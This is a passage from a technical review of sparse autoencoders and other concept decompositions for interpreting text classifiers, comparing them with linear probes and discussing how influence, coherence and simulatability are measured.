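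The commenter also doubted that even an ideal SAE would do well, and it is easy to construct a case where it wouldn't. Suppose a text counts as political if it expresses any of 40 equally common concepts, such as elections or taxes, and an SAE has a perfect feature for each. If each political text expresses only one of them, a probe on 16 of these features detects 40% of the political texts and gives the other 60% the same score as non-political ones. Its AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A probe on the raw activations can use the sum of all 40 concept directions, which separates the classes perfectly if those directions are at right angles to one another and to everything else in the texts.

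An SAE probe with 128 features would have enough to cover all 40 concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that AUC rose with the number of features on almost every dataset, as expected if many labels combine several concepts. But the larger probes gave no consistent advantage.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task. In a 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to rely on basic concepts such as danger or violence, which should carry over to new kinds of request. They thought a probe on all the neurons could more easily rely on incidental wording.

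The researchers used the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The training set had 4,046 prompts, built from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. Jailbreaks are instructions meant to get around a model's restrictions, such as asking it to play a character. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and ways of making prompts innocent that were not in the training set.

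The linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. Single SAE features did much worse. Probes with around 20 features fitted the training prompts and worked on new prompts of the same kind but lost accuracy on the shifted prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

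Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This removes the limit on the number of features, so any loss must come from the reconstruction. Compared with a probe on the original activations, AUC fell by 0.0018 on new prompts of the same kind and by 0.048 on the shifted prompts. For the SAE with further training, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. The reconstruction seems to omit information that matters little for familiar prompts but more for unfamiliar ones.

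The linear probe's AUC was already close to the maximum of 1, so SAE probes had almost no room to beat it, but they could have matched it and did not. The comparison also put SAEs at a less obvious disadvantage, because the linear probe benefited from a discovery made with the SAE. An early version of the data contained questions only among the harmless prompts. The researchers noticed this because one of the best SAE features responded to question marks, and they corrected the data before the final comparison.

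Smith and colleagues don't know why the features failed. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few basic concepts, or the SAE may have missed the concepts that matter or captured them imprecisely. Features for incidental wording may also be as easy to select as relevant ones. The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, citing its own negative results and those of other groups. It expects SAEs to remain useful for some tasks, particularly exploring unexplained failures.

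### Why one group found an advantage

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion with SAEs from the same public collection. Their text tasks included detecting toxic comments, unsafe requests and jailbreaks. For toxic comments in several languages, they report an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90 with SAE features, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations, across different amounts of training data.

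| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used for SAE features | Last token in the main tests | Sum over all tokens |
| Features used | 16 or 128 | All |
| Feature values | Continuous | 1 if the sum exceeds 1, otherwise 0 |
| Ordinary classifiers | Five methods on the last token | Logistic regression on the last token, and one on word counts |
| Main score | AUC | F1 averaged over classes |

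The comparison by Gallifant and colleagues changes both the type of representation and the tokens it covers. Their SAE probe uses features summed over every token, while the ordinary probe uses only the last token's activation. A toxic word early in a comment adds directly to the sum, but it affects the last activation only if the model has carried the information forward.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters while trying to explain an earlier result from Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. Anthropic had represented each text by each feature's highest score on any token. For the ordinary probe, it took the maximum of each neuron in the same way, which puts that probe at a disadvantage. If two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), taking the maximum of each neuron gives (3, 3), which describes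 neither token. This is less of a problem for features, because a feature's maximum still shows whether any token expressed its concept.

A better ordinary probe learns which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one with two directions, q and v:

score = α₁(a₁·v) + α₂(a₂·v) + … + αₙ(aₙ·v), with α = softmax(a₁·q, …, aₙ·q)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the text's n tokens. The direction v measures the concept at each token, and q determines how much weight each token gets. This is a simple form of the attention that transformers use.

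When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all tokens, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could too. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60. The counts are small, but they show that a weak baseline can produce much of an apparent advantage.

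*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binary feature values made SAE probes worse, but they binarized the maximum over tokens, while Gallifant and colleagues binarized the sum. If a feature scores 0.4 on three words, its sum is 1.2, which becomes 1 under the rule of Gallifant and colleagues. Its maximum is 0.4, which becomes 0 in the replication. The sum also grows with the length of the text, which could help or hurt depending on the dataset.

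The advantage of SAE features is also less consistent than the headline figures suggest. Gallifant and colleagues report 12 comparisons on toxic comments, covering two versions of the nine-billion-parameter model, three layers, and original and translated texts. SAE features have the higher F1 in seven, raw activations in four, and they tie in one. The average F1 is 0.769 for both. Because the ordinary probe used only the last token, even these equal averages may overstate the SAE's relative performance. Settling the question would require testing an ordinary probe with access to all tokens on the same tasks.

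### Sparse probing as a test of the SAE

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use SAE probes to compare SAEs with each other. They test more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, one of which is the accuracy of a probe with one, two or five features. They focus on the probe with one feature, because an SAE would be easiest to use if each concept had its own feature. They call this measure diagnostic, and they acknowledge that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

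*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports accuracies for a public SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on activations from the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Test | One feature | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's original 5 datasets | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| The 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues | 76.3% | 80.0% |

On the original datasets, four extra features add 13 points, so no single feature captures those labels well. The SAE may have split each concept among several features, or the probe may be combining features only loosely related to the label. On the larger collection, the gain is less than 4 points, so how well single features appear to match concepts depends heavily on the datasets.

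Small differences between SAEs are also hard to measure. Chanin ran the original test with one feature five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated that two SAEs must differ by at least 3.5 points for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably. For the version with 113 datasets, the threshold was 0.4 points. He found that version the most reliable of the measures he audited, though it still did not reliably separate variants of one design.

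These limits matter for claims that newer SAEs have overcome the problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features so that the smaller groups also work on their own, did best on sparse probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Even an improved SAE probe may still do worse than an ordinary one.

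*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reran the sparse-probing task of Kantamneni and colleagues and got 92.21 for both SAE features and raw activations. It also tested DL-FISTA, which replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate optimization for each activation, much as sparse semi-NMF does. DL-FISTA scored 92.38, a lead about as large as the stated uncertainty. In a comparison on Gemma-2-2B, it beat a TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 1.2 points on average. It beat the raw-activation probe on six of them, and its average lead across all eight was 0.2 points. Part of the SAE's disadvantage may therefore come from its encoder rather than from describing activations with a few features. But if accuracy were the only goal, a 0.2-point gain over the probe would hardly justify the extra computation.

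### Concepts nobody has named

*Position* responds to these results by arguing that SAEs are suited to discovering concepts, not detecting known ones. In the 113 datasets, someone had already named the concept and labeled examples of it. The same was true of another large evaluation the paper discusses. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detected 500 listed concepts, and four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting a language model, beat the SAE.

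The main example in *Position* is HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues' method for selecting SAE features of text embeddings that predict an outcome. Its applications include studying what makes people click on news headlines and what distinguishes the speeches of the two parties in the US Congress. The features learned from headlines include "Protests or actions of dissent" and "Cats or cat-related topics". Those learned from speeches include criticism of inaction by Congress and mentions of a person named Katie or Kathryn.

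An ordinary probe could predict clicks from the same embeddings, perhaps more accurately, but it would return a single direction that mixes everything associated with clicks. A researcher would have to work out what that direction contains. HypotheSAEs returns separate candidate hypotheses, which the researcher can check one at a time on newly labeled texts.

The lower accuracy of SAE probes neither refutes nor supports the argument about discovery. For that purpose, SAEs should be compared with other discovery methods, such as asking a language model to read the headlines and propose hypotheses, or inspecting the texts to which an ordinary probe gives the highest scores. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the second approach on two datasets where SAE features had revealed a problem.

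In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A feature that responds mostly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran the ordinary probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The predictions of a feature for ungrammatical text often differed from the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed were in fact ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". Logistic regression revealed similar labeling errors. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the label for 25% of them. The single feature was more accurate than the ordinary probe on those sentences, but the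 two were about equally accurate on the whole set. The feature's advantage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that follows the original labels less closely will do better on sentences where those labels are wrong.

In both cases, the researchers found the problem with an SAE first, so they already knew what to expect when they looked for it with an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and Engels also doubt that a probe would reveal a shortcut that was only the second or third most important, since it has only one direction to inspect. Smith and colleagues say they might never have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. These examples make the discovery argument worth taking seriously, but there are only a few of them. A stronger test would plant several shortcuts in a dataset and count how many each method finds in a fixed amount of time.

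### Predicting labels and explaining decisions

HypotheSAEs and the searches for dataset problems explain a dataset's labels by finding properties of the texts that correlate with clicks, a political party or the label "harmless". Smith and colleagues note that this doesn't require an SAE for the model one plans to use, because the aim is to learn about the data. To explain a classifier's decisions, a researcher would at least have to replace the dataset's labels with the classifier's own predictions, as Le Bail and colleagues do in ClassifSAE.

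Classifying text correctly differs most from explaining a classifier where the classifier is wrong. If a classifier mislabels 10% of news stories, a perfectly accurate SAE probe trained on the correct labels would disagree with it on all of those stories. The probe would classify news well, but it would not explain why the classifier labeled a basketball report "World".

Accurately predicting a model's behavior from features doesn't show that those features helped produce it. Gallifant and colleagues trained SAE probes to predict whether the nine-billion-parameter Gemma chat model would answer a question correctly. Features from the two-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. The larger model can't have used the smaller one's features, so the probe trained on them must have detected something about the questions that made them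 easy or hard for both models.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a feature represents the concept in the label. Kantamneni and colleagues included three datasets made from AG News, each labeled by whether an article belongs to a particular category. One SAE feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on all three. Topic can't explain this result, because a single score can separate at most two categories from the rest, one by ranking it highest and the other by ranking it lowest. Kantamneni and colleagues list the feature among those that track text length. Its automatic description is about mathematical and programming notation, not length or news.

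Low accuracy is easier to interpret than high accuracy. If a feature supposedly represents sales figures but can't separate articles with sales figures from articles without them, the description is wrong or incomplete. High accuracy on varied texts makes the description more credible, especially if the counterexamples rule out simple alternatives such as length. The number of features also matters, because a probe that needs 100,000 of them may be very accurate but no easier for a person to read than the raw activations.

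## Whether components that read clearly also drive the decision

A component can match a concept closely and still have no effect on the classifier's label. For example, a film-review classifier might represent praise of the acting as a separate direction but base its label only on what the review says about the plot. Le Bail and colleagues therefore measured influence and coherence separately when they compared five decomposition methods on seven language models that classify text. They conclude that current methods must trade off influence against coherence, though this conclusion depends heavily on what their measures respond to.

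### Counting the labels that change

Their measure of completeness is recovery accuracy, the share of texts that keep their label when the reconstruction â replaces the activation a. Setting the score of component j to zero gives a second reconstruction, â₋ⱼ. The label-flip rate is the share of texts whose label differs between â and â₋ⱼ. Total variation distance (TVD) also registers changes too small to flip a label:

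TVDⱼ = ½ Σ |g_c(â) − g_c(â₋ⱼ)|, summed over the classes c

Here g_c is the probability the classifier assigns to class c. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much probability moves between classes.

Le Bail and colleagues call an average global if it covers all texts and conditional if it covers only the texts that express the component. A feature for Olympic basketball might flip the label of every text where it is active and still have a global flip rate near zero, because few articles mention the subject. Their main comparison uses conditional rates to avoid penalizing sparse features.

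The three sentences from the NMF example show the difference. Component 1 represents praise of the acting, component 2 represents complaints about the plot, and the logit for the positive class is a₁ − a₂ + 0.5. To compute TVD, we convert each logit to a probability with the logistic function.

| | Removing component 1 (praise) | Removing component 2 (complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped, all texts | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
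| Labels flipped, texts that express it | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| TVD, all texts | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| TVD, texts that express it | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Praise has a flip rate of zero, but removing it from sentence 1 still lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.62. The label stays positive only because the head adds 0.5 to every logit. If the head subtracted 0.5 instead, all three sentences would keep their original labels with nothing removed, but removing praise would flip sentence 1 and removing complaints would flip only sentence 3. Each component would then have a conditional flip rate of one in two.

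How often an intervention flips a classifier's prediction depends on how close the texts are to the decision boundary. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), a probe detects AI-written text from BERT's activations. Swapping in activations from human-written text flipped the prediction for 8.15% of texts from Cohere's model, which were nearest the boundary, and 1.07% of texts from LLaMA. The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that removing the sparse autoencoder features for an emotion changed fewer than 20% of correct predictions in some layers and around 80% in the final ones.

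Recovery accuracy can also be high for a poor reconstruction. If a classifier labels 75% of tweets inoffensive, a reconstruction that made it answer "inoffensive" every time would score 75%. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that tests that run a model on an SAE's reconstructions can rank SAEs against each other but don't give an absolute measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness here means how well an explanation reflects what the model computes.

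### Activations the classifier has never met

Removing praise from sentence 1 leaves the activation (0, 0, 0), which none of the three sentences produces. The classifier's answer there depends only on its offset. Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Training fits the later layers to activations that texts produce, so their response to other activations is partly accidental. A flipped label may mean that the classifier relied on the component, or that the edit produced an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

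*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common ways of editing activations, including replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction. It compared sets of activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

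Edits don't always push activations outside their natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared edited activations in the language model Gemma 3 with the originals and found that their direction and length stayed within that range. As a control, it made the same edits one token later. These edits shifted the activations about as much, but one that restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at the token under study restored none at the control token. Le Bail and colleagues' benchmark has no comparable check.

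Removing more components doesn't always have a larger effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed SAE features from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model in order of importance. The flip rate rose to 0.31 after 96 features, then fell to 0.10 after all 126. The paper attributes the fall to low-ranked features that push in inconsistent directions. A deletion curve like COCKATIEL's could therefore give a different impression depending on where it stops.

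Keeping a few components and removing the rest has a similar complication. In sentence 3, keeping only the complaints gives a logit of −3.5, while keeping both components gives −1.5, so the part supports the negative label more than twice as strongly as the whole. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that measures based on normalized logits can score a part higher than the whole, and also reports how often the label stays the same. A classifier's predictions matched those from the full set of concepts 62% to 88% of the time when only ten concepts were kept, and 26% to 48% of the time when those ten were removed.

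Removing components one at a time can miss influence that several of them share. Suppose the score for "Sports" is 0 before two features each add 2 to it, and the score for "World" is 1. Removing either feature leaves "Sports" ahead, but removing both changes the label to "World". Le Bail and colleagues found signs of such overlap in Pythia-1B on AG News. Removing a few of the features linked to a class did less damage with a plain SAE than with other methods, but removing all of them did about as much damage as it did with ClassifSAE, their own method.

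A score of zero also means something different in ICA. In NMF and SAEs, it means that the component or feature is absent from the text. ICA subtracts the average activation first, so zero is the average score. Removing an ICA component by setting its score to zero therefore makes the text average on that component, which may be a much milder change than removing an NMF component or SAE feature.

### Measuring coherence with a sentence encoder

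To measure coherence without human raters, Le Bail and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. For each component, they cluster the texts' scores into a high and a low group and treat the high group as expressing the component. ConceptSim is the average similarity within that group:

ConceptSim(j) = average of cos(e(x), e(y)) over all pairs of texts x and y that express component j

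Here e(x) is the vector for text x. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

SentenceSim(k) is the average similarity between two texts that share exactly k of their five strongest components. It should rise with k if the components capture meaning. On GPT-J and Pythia-1B, texts that shared all five were more similar under ClassifSAE than under the other methods. However, a typical text activates only about two of ClassifSAE's twenty features, and it is unclear how the rest of its top five are chosen.

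Both measures assume that texts that share a concept are similar overall. For example, a sentence encoder might represent each text with three numbers, for sport, business and negation, and give negation little weight.

| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| The striker did not score | (1, 0, 0.2) |
| The bank did not raise rates | (0, 1, 0.2) |
| The striker scored twice | (1, 0, 0) |

A component that detects negation perfectly is active on the text about the striker who did not score and the text about the bank, and has a ConceptSim of 0.04. A component that only repeats the label "Sports" is active on the two texts about strikers and has a ConceptSim of 0.98. The negation component might still be the more useful explanation, particularly in a sentiment classifier, where "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

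The benchmark's results suggest that this is a practical problem. On AG News, which sorts articles by topic, ConceptSim ranges from about 0.06 for ICA to between 0.14 and 0.16 for ClassifSAE. On IMDB, where the reviews are all about films but differ in opinion, every method on every model scores between 0.29 and 0.32. The methods may all have failed to find coherent components in film reviews, but the encoder is probably part of the problem. The reviews average 234 words, so a remark about the acting that two of them share would be a small part of each.

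Le Bail and colleagues cite earlier evidence that cosine similarity agrees with human judgment. That evidence comes from *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which applies standards from psychological testing to measures of this kind. A reliable measure gives nearly the same result when it is rerun or used on different texts, and a valid one agrees with other evidence about the property it is meant to measure. Li and colleagues scored 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from Pythia-70M, a small text-generating model, and required a reliability of at least 0.9.

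Four measures failed: two that counted how often words occur together, one that used the slope of the training loss, and one in which a language model described a component and then predicted its activations from the description. Cosine similarity passed, and its ranking of the components correlated at 0.70 with people's ratings of how readable the activating words were.

But that result supports a different measure from ConceptSim. Li and colleagues compared the individual words that activated a component and the most influential words around them, while ConceptSim compares whole texts. A negation component might score well on the word-level measure, because "not" and "never" probably have similar vectors. Le Bail and colleagues did not compare ConceptSim with human ratings.

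### ConceptSHAP: sharing the credit

Like ClassifSAE, two older methods in the benchmark use the classifier's output to find their components. The first of them comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They define completeness as

η = (accuracy from the component scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance accuracy)

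To measure the accuracy from the scores, a small trained network converts the scores back into activations, which the rest of the classifier then labels. Subtracting chance accuracy reduces the credit for guessing. Training adjusts the directions to raise η. Another term in the training objective moves each direction closer to its nearest texts and further from the other directions, which should make the directions easier to distinguish and name.

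ConceptSHAP was originally the name of the importance score that Yeh and colleagues give each component, but later papers use it for the whole method. The score is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For m components, it is

sⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with j) − η(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, and |S| is the number of components in S. Each term measures how much completeness rises when j is added to S.

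We can apply the Shapley rule to the three sentences by using recovery accuracy as η. With no components, every logit is 0.5 and one of the three labels is correct. Praise alone still gives one correct label, while complaints alone give all three. Adding complaints therefore raises accuracy from one third to 1, whether they are added before or after praise, so they get all the credit. For the two overlapping sports features, the Shapley rule would divide the credit equally, although removing either one alone changes no label.

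Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network that classifies IMDB reviews and found four components with a completeness of 0.97. Two are mostly negative and two mostly positive, which fits the view that a sentiment classifier needs few concepts. They then took excerpts close to each component and appended them to the reviews. Excerpts with words such as "worst" and "awful" lowered the average prediction score from 0.516 to 0.103, while milder complaints lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the component for milder complaints has the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280.

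The two tests measure different things. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the component for milder complaints may help recognize weakly negative reviews, which would add more to completeness than a second signal for obviously negative ones. Appending text also avoids artificial activations, but it can't isolate a component, because an excerpt that contains "awful" would probably lower the score whichever direction was used to select it.

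### HI-Concept: training for influence

A set of components can preserve nearly all of a classifier's labels even though removing one component changes almost nothing. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) found this in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, using PCA on a BERT model for AG News. Reconstructions from ten components preserved 99.79% of the labels, but removing one component changed that percentage by only 0.01 points on average.

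Their method, HI-Concept, adds a loss that rewards influence directly:

causality loss = −Σ |g(â) − g(â₋ⱼ)|

The sum runs over the training texts and a random selection of components. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the loss maximizes the change in output when a component is removed. Other terms penalize changed predictions and reconstruction errors, and HI-Concept keeps the term from Yeh and colleagues that pulls directions toward texts and pushes them apart from each other. On the same BERT model, removing one HI-Concept component changed recovery accuracy by 10.54 points on average, compared with 2.95 without the causality loss. Recovery accuracy itself stayed at 99.9%.

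The loss may have led training to directions that BERT relies on more heavily, but it may also have changed how the decoder responds to a missing score. HI-Concept's decoder is a two-layer network trained together with the directions. Suppose two components are active on every sports article and on no others. One possible decoder produces a sports activation if at least one of them is active, and a second does so only if both are. Both decoders recover every label. Removing one component flips no labels with the first decoder but flips every sports label with the second. The causality loss therefore favors the second, even though BERT and the component scores are the same in both cases. NMF and SAE decoders have less freedom, since removing a component always subtracts its direction multiplied by its score.

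Zhao and colleagues also asked four annotators to pick the words most responsible for the predicted label in each of 100 news articles, up to three per article. HI-Concept gave those words an average impact score of 0.83, against 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. This shows that HI-Concept highlights words people consider important, but not that BERT relies on those words, because people don't know what BERT relies on.

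In their other experiments, removing a component usually changed predictions most when the number of components was close to the number of classes. Components from BERT's later layers were more coherent, but most corresponded to a single class. A set of components that does little more than duplicate the labels could therefore score well on both influence and coherence in the benchmark.

### What the benchmark found

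Le Bail and colleagues used AG News, IMDB and two sets of tweets, one labeled for offensive language and one for sentiment. Their seven models range from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with eight billion. They fine-tuned five and used soft-prompt tuning for Mistral and Llama, which trains only a few extra input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They used each method to extract 20 components from activations near the end of the network.

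The table gives averages over the four datasets. Flip rates are conditional, and "active" is the average share of texts that express a component.

| Method | Flip rate, BERT | Flip rate, Llama | ConceptSim, BERT | ConceptSim, Llama | Active, BERT | Active, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.48% | 3.74% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.63% | 2.38% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 38% | 25% |
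| HI-Concept | 29.66% | 7.30% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 39% | 61% |
| Plain SAE | 2.04% | 16.03% | 0.31 | 0.07 | 20% | 42% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.86% | 17.56% | 0.45 | 0.37 | 10% | 10% |

These ConceptSim values are standardized, so 0.45 means that two texts sharing a component are 0.45 standard deviations more similar than two random texts from the same dataset. Even the best components therefore group texts that are only moderately similar, as measured by the encoder.

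HI-Concept has the highest average flip rate on six of the seven models but comes third on Llama. ClassifSAE is second on most models, though the plain SAE is slightly ahead on Mistral (11.60% against 11.30%). Flip rates also differ widely between datasets. On BERT, HI-Concept's flip rate is 53.03% for AG News but 1.66% for offensive tweets, where ClassifSAE reaches 10.34%. Le Bail and colleagues trained every method with a single random seed, so their results don't show how much of this variation would disappear in a second run.

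The ClassifSAE paper reports that ClassifSAE has the highest ConceptSim score for every pair of model and dataset, but its detailed results support this for only 22 of the 28 pairs. On IMDB, the plain SAE and HI-Concept both score slightly higher than ClassifSAE on BERT, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia model. On Llama, ConceptSHAP has the highest average over the four datasets.

The plain SAE's strong result on Llama depends partly on tweet sentiment. Its flip rate is highest on that dataset, at about 29%, but its reconstructions preserved only 70.5% of Llama's labels there. The flip rate compares two reconstructions, so it counts flips from labels that Llama never gave to the original activation. Without tweet sentiment, the average flip rate is 11.9% for the plain SAE and 16.8% for ClassifSAE.

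Conditional averaging favors ClassifSAE over ICA. ICA's scores are never exactly zero, so its components count as active on every text, and its conditional and global flip rates are the same. On BERT, an average ICA component changes 2.48% of all labels. An average ClassifSAE component changes 9.86% of the labels where it is active, but it is active on only about a tenth of all texts, so it changes roughly 1% of all labels. The conditional rate is a reasonable choice for explaining individual decisions, but finding the components with the most influence over the whole dataset requires the global rate, which is probably higher for ICA than for ClassifSAE.

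ICA's low ConceptSim is uninformative for a similar reason. A group that contains every text is exactly as coherent as the dataset, so it scores zero on the standardized scale. The texts with the strongest scores on an ICA component might still have something in common.

### Is there a trade-off?

HI-Concept has a lower average ConceptSim than ConceptSHAP on all seven models. Le Bail and colleagues think this results from training for influence, because HI-Concept adds the causality loss to ConceptSHAP. But they also gave the two methods different thresholds, which a component's score has to exceed to count. They started ConceptSHAP at 0.3 and lowered it to 0.2 or 0.1 where recovery accuracy required it. For HI-Concept they used 0.05, which is one divided by the number of components, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. A lower threshold lets a component respond to more texts, which are likely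 to be less alike. Running both methods at the same threshold would show how much of the gap comes from the causality loss.

Better evidence comes from Le Bail and colleagues, who switched parts of ClassifSAE on and off for Pythia-1B on AG News. The penalty on features that activate too often raised coherence (ConceptSim), and the added classifier raised influence (TVD). Coherence was highest with the penalty alone, so adding the classifier increased influence but reduced coherence somewhat. This shows a trade-off within one method, but only for a single model and dataset.

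In the same experiment, the results closely follow the training objectives. HI-Concept, which trains for changes in the output, usually leads on flip rate, while ClassifSAE, which limits how many texts a feature can cover, usually leads on ConceptSim. ClassifSAE's advantage on ConceptSim also depends on how the benchmark averages the scores. Flip rate counts every component equally, but ConceptSim weights each component by its number of pairs of texts, so a component active on 1,000 texts counts about 100 times as much as one active on 100. Broad components therefore dominate the ConceptSim average, and ClassifSAE's penalty discourages them.

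Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.0 to 0.3 between their measures of readability and faithfulness, so readable components were no less influential than unreadable ones. This is evidence against a general conflict between influence and coherence, which should also appear among the components of a single model. However, the correlations are too weak to infer influence from readability. Li and colleagues studied models that predict the next token, and a classifier might behave differently.

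Measures of influence don't agree closely with one another either. The faithfulness measures that Li and colleagues tested had an average correlation of only about 0.5, although they all measure how editing the activation changes the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight definitions of faithfulness and argues that the concept leaves substantive choices open, so different measures can rank the same explanations differently. A trade-off found with flip rates might not appear with another measure.

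Restricting a classifier to readable features need not reduce its accuracy much. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a Gemma model that they had fine-tuned to detect AI-written text. They had a language model describe each feature and kept only the features whose descriptions predicted their activations well. A linear classifier on those features had an F1 of 96.8 on new texts of the same kind, compared with 97.5 using all the features and 98.0 for the detector itself.

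The readable features therefore contain nearly all the information the task requires. They may also share the detector's weaknesses. On one set of unfamiliar texts, the detector had an F1 of 75.2 and the readable features had 75.4, while readable features from the same model before fine-tuning reached 92.2. But Dugan and colleagues trained their linear classifier on the true labels, so its accuracy doesn't show that the detector relies on those features.

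These comparisons don't establish how well NMF would perform. Le Bail and colleagues describe COCKATIEL, which uses NMF, among earlier methods, but their benchmark includes no form of NMF. Unlike ICA components, NMF components can be absent from a text, so conditional flip rates would be meaningful for them. NMF's linear decoder also couldn't learn the kind of switching that HI-Concept's decoder could. For models with negative activations, semi-NMF could be tested on the same cached activations as the other methods, with the same number of components (20) and the same tests.

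## Whether component explanations help someone predict the classifier

Le Bail and colleagues measured how components affect a classifier and how similar their texts are, but their benchmark does not test what a reader learns from the components. Simulatability tests this by measuring the share of the classifier's labels on new texts that a reader predicts correctly after studying an explanation. Fel and colleagues had used it to test NMF components on image classifiers.

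*ConSim* (Poché and colleagues) reports a much larger test on text classifiers, with language models as the readers, in which NMF ranked first. A year later, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) showed that the readers often answered without using the explanations, and that an explanation naming only the predicted class could beat every real method.

### Studying the classifier, then predicting it

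A simulatability test has three phases. In the initial phase, the reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a global explanation, which describes the main components and the classes each one supports. In the learning phase, the reader sees example texts with the classifier's labels. Some versions add a local explanation of which components contributed to each label. In the evaluation phase, the reader gets new texts without labels or explanations and predicts the classifier's label for each.

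The last phase has to omit the explanations because they can reveal the answer. In the NMF example, sentence 3 has a logit of −1.5 for the positive class, which is the sum of 2 from praise of the acting, −4 from complaints about the plot and an offset of 0.5. A reader who saw these contributions could add them up and answer "negative" without having learned anything about the classifier. If the explanations appear only in earlier phases, the reader has to apply what they learned from them to texts the explanations don't cover.

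The reader also has to predict the classifier's label when the classifier is wrong. Otherwise, anyone good at classifying the texts would score well on an accurate classifier. Half of the texts in *ConSim* are therefore texts that the classifier mislabeled.

Tests with people are expensive. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, spent about $4,000 on a study with 173 participants in seven groups. Comparing many decompositions on many classifiers would take far more people, and Poché and colleagues add that superficial details of the presentation can affect human answers. They used GPT-4o-mini in place of human readers, at a cost of about $7. They call a language model used this way a "user-LLM"; the follow-up calls it a simulator. They cite earlier work in which conclusions from such models tended to agree with those from human studies, but acknowledge there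 is no proof that people would rank these explanations in the same order.

### The ranking in ConSim

Poché and colleagues used four datasets: biographies labeled with one of ten occupations, two sets of film reviews, from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, and tweets labeled by emotion. They explained DistilBERT, T5 (an encoder-decoder transformer) and Llama-3-8B. They also explained copies of DistilBERT and T5 with an added ReLU, fine-tuned so that the activations at the cut were never negative. They compared NMF, SAEs, ICA, PCA and SVD with two baselines, one that treats each raw neuron as a component and one that gives the simulator no explanation.

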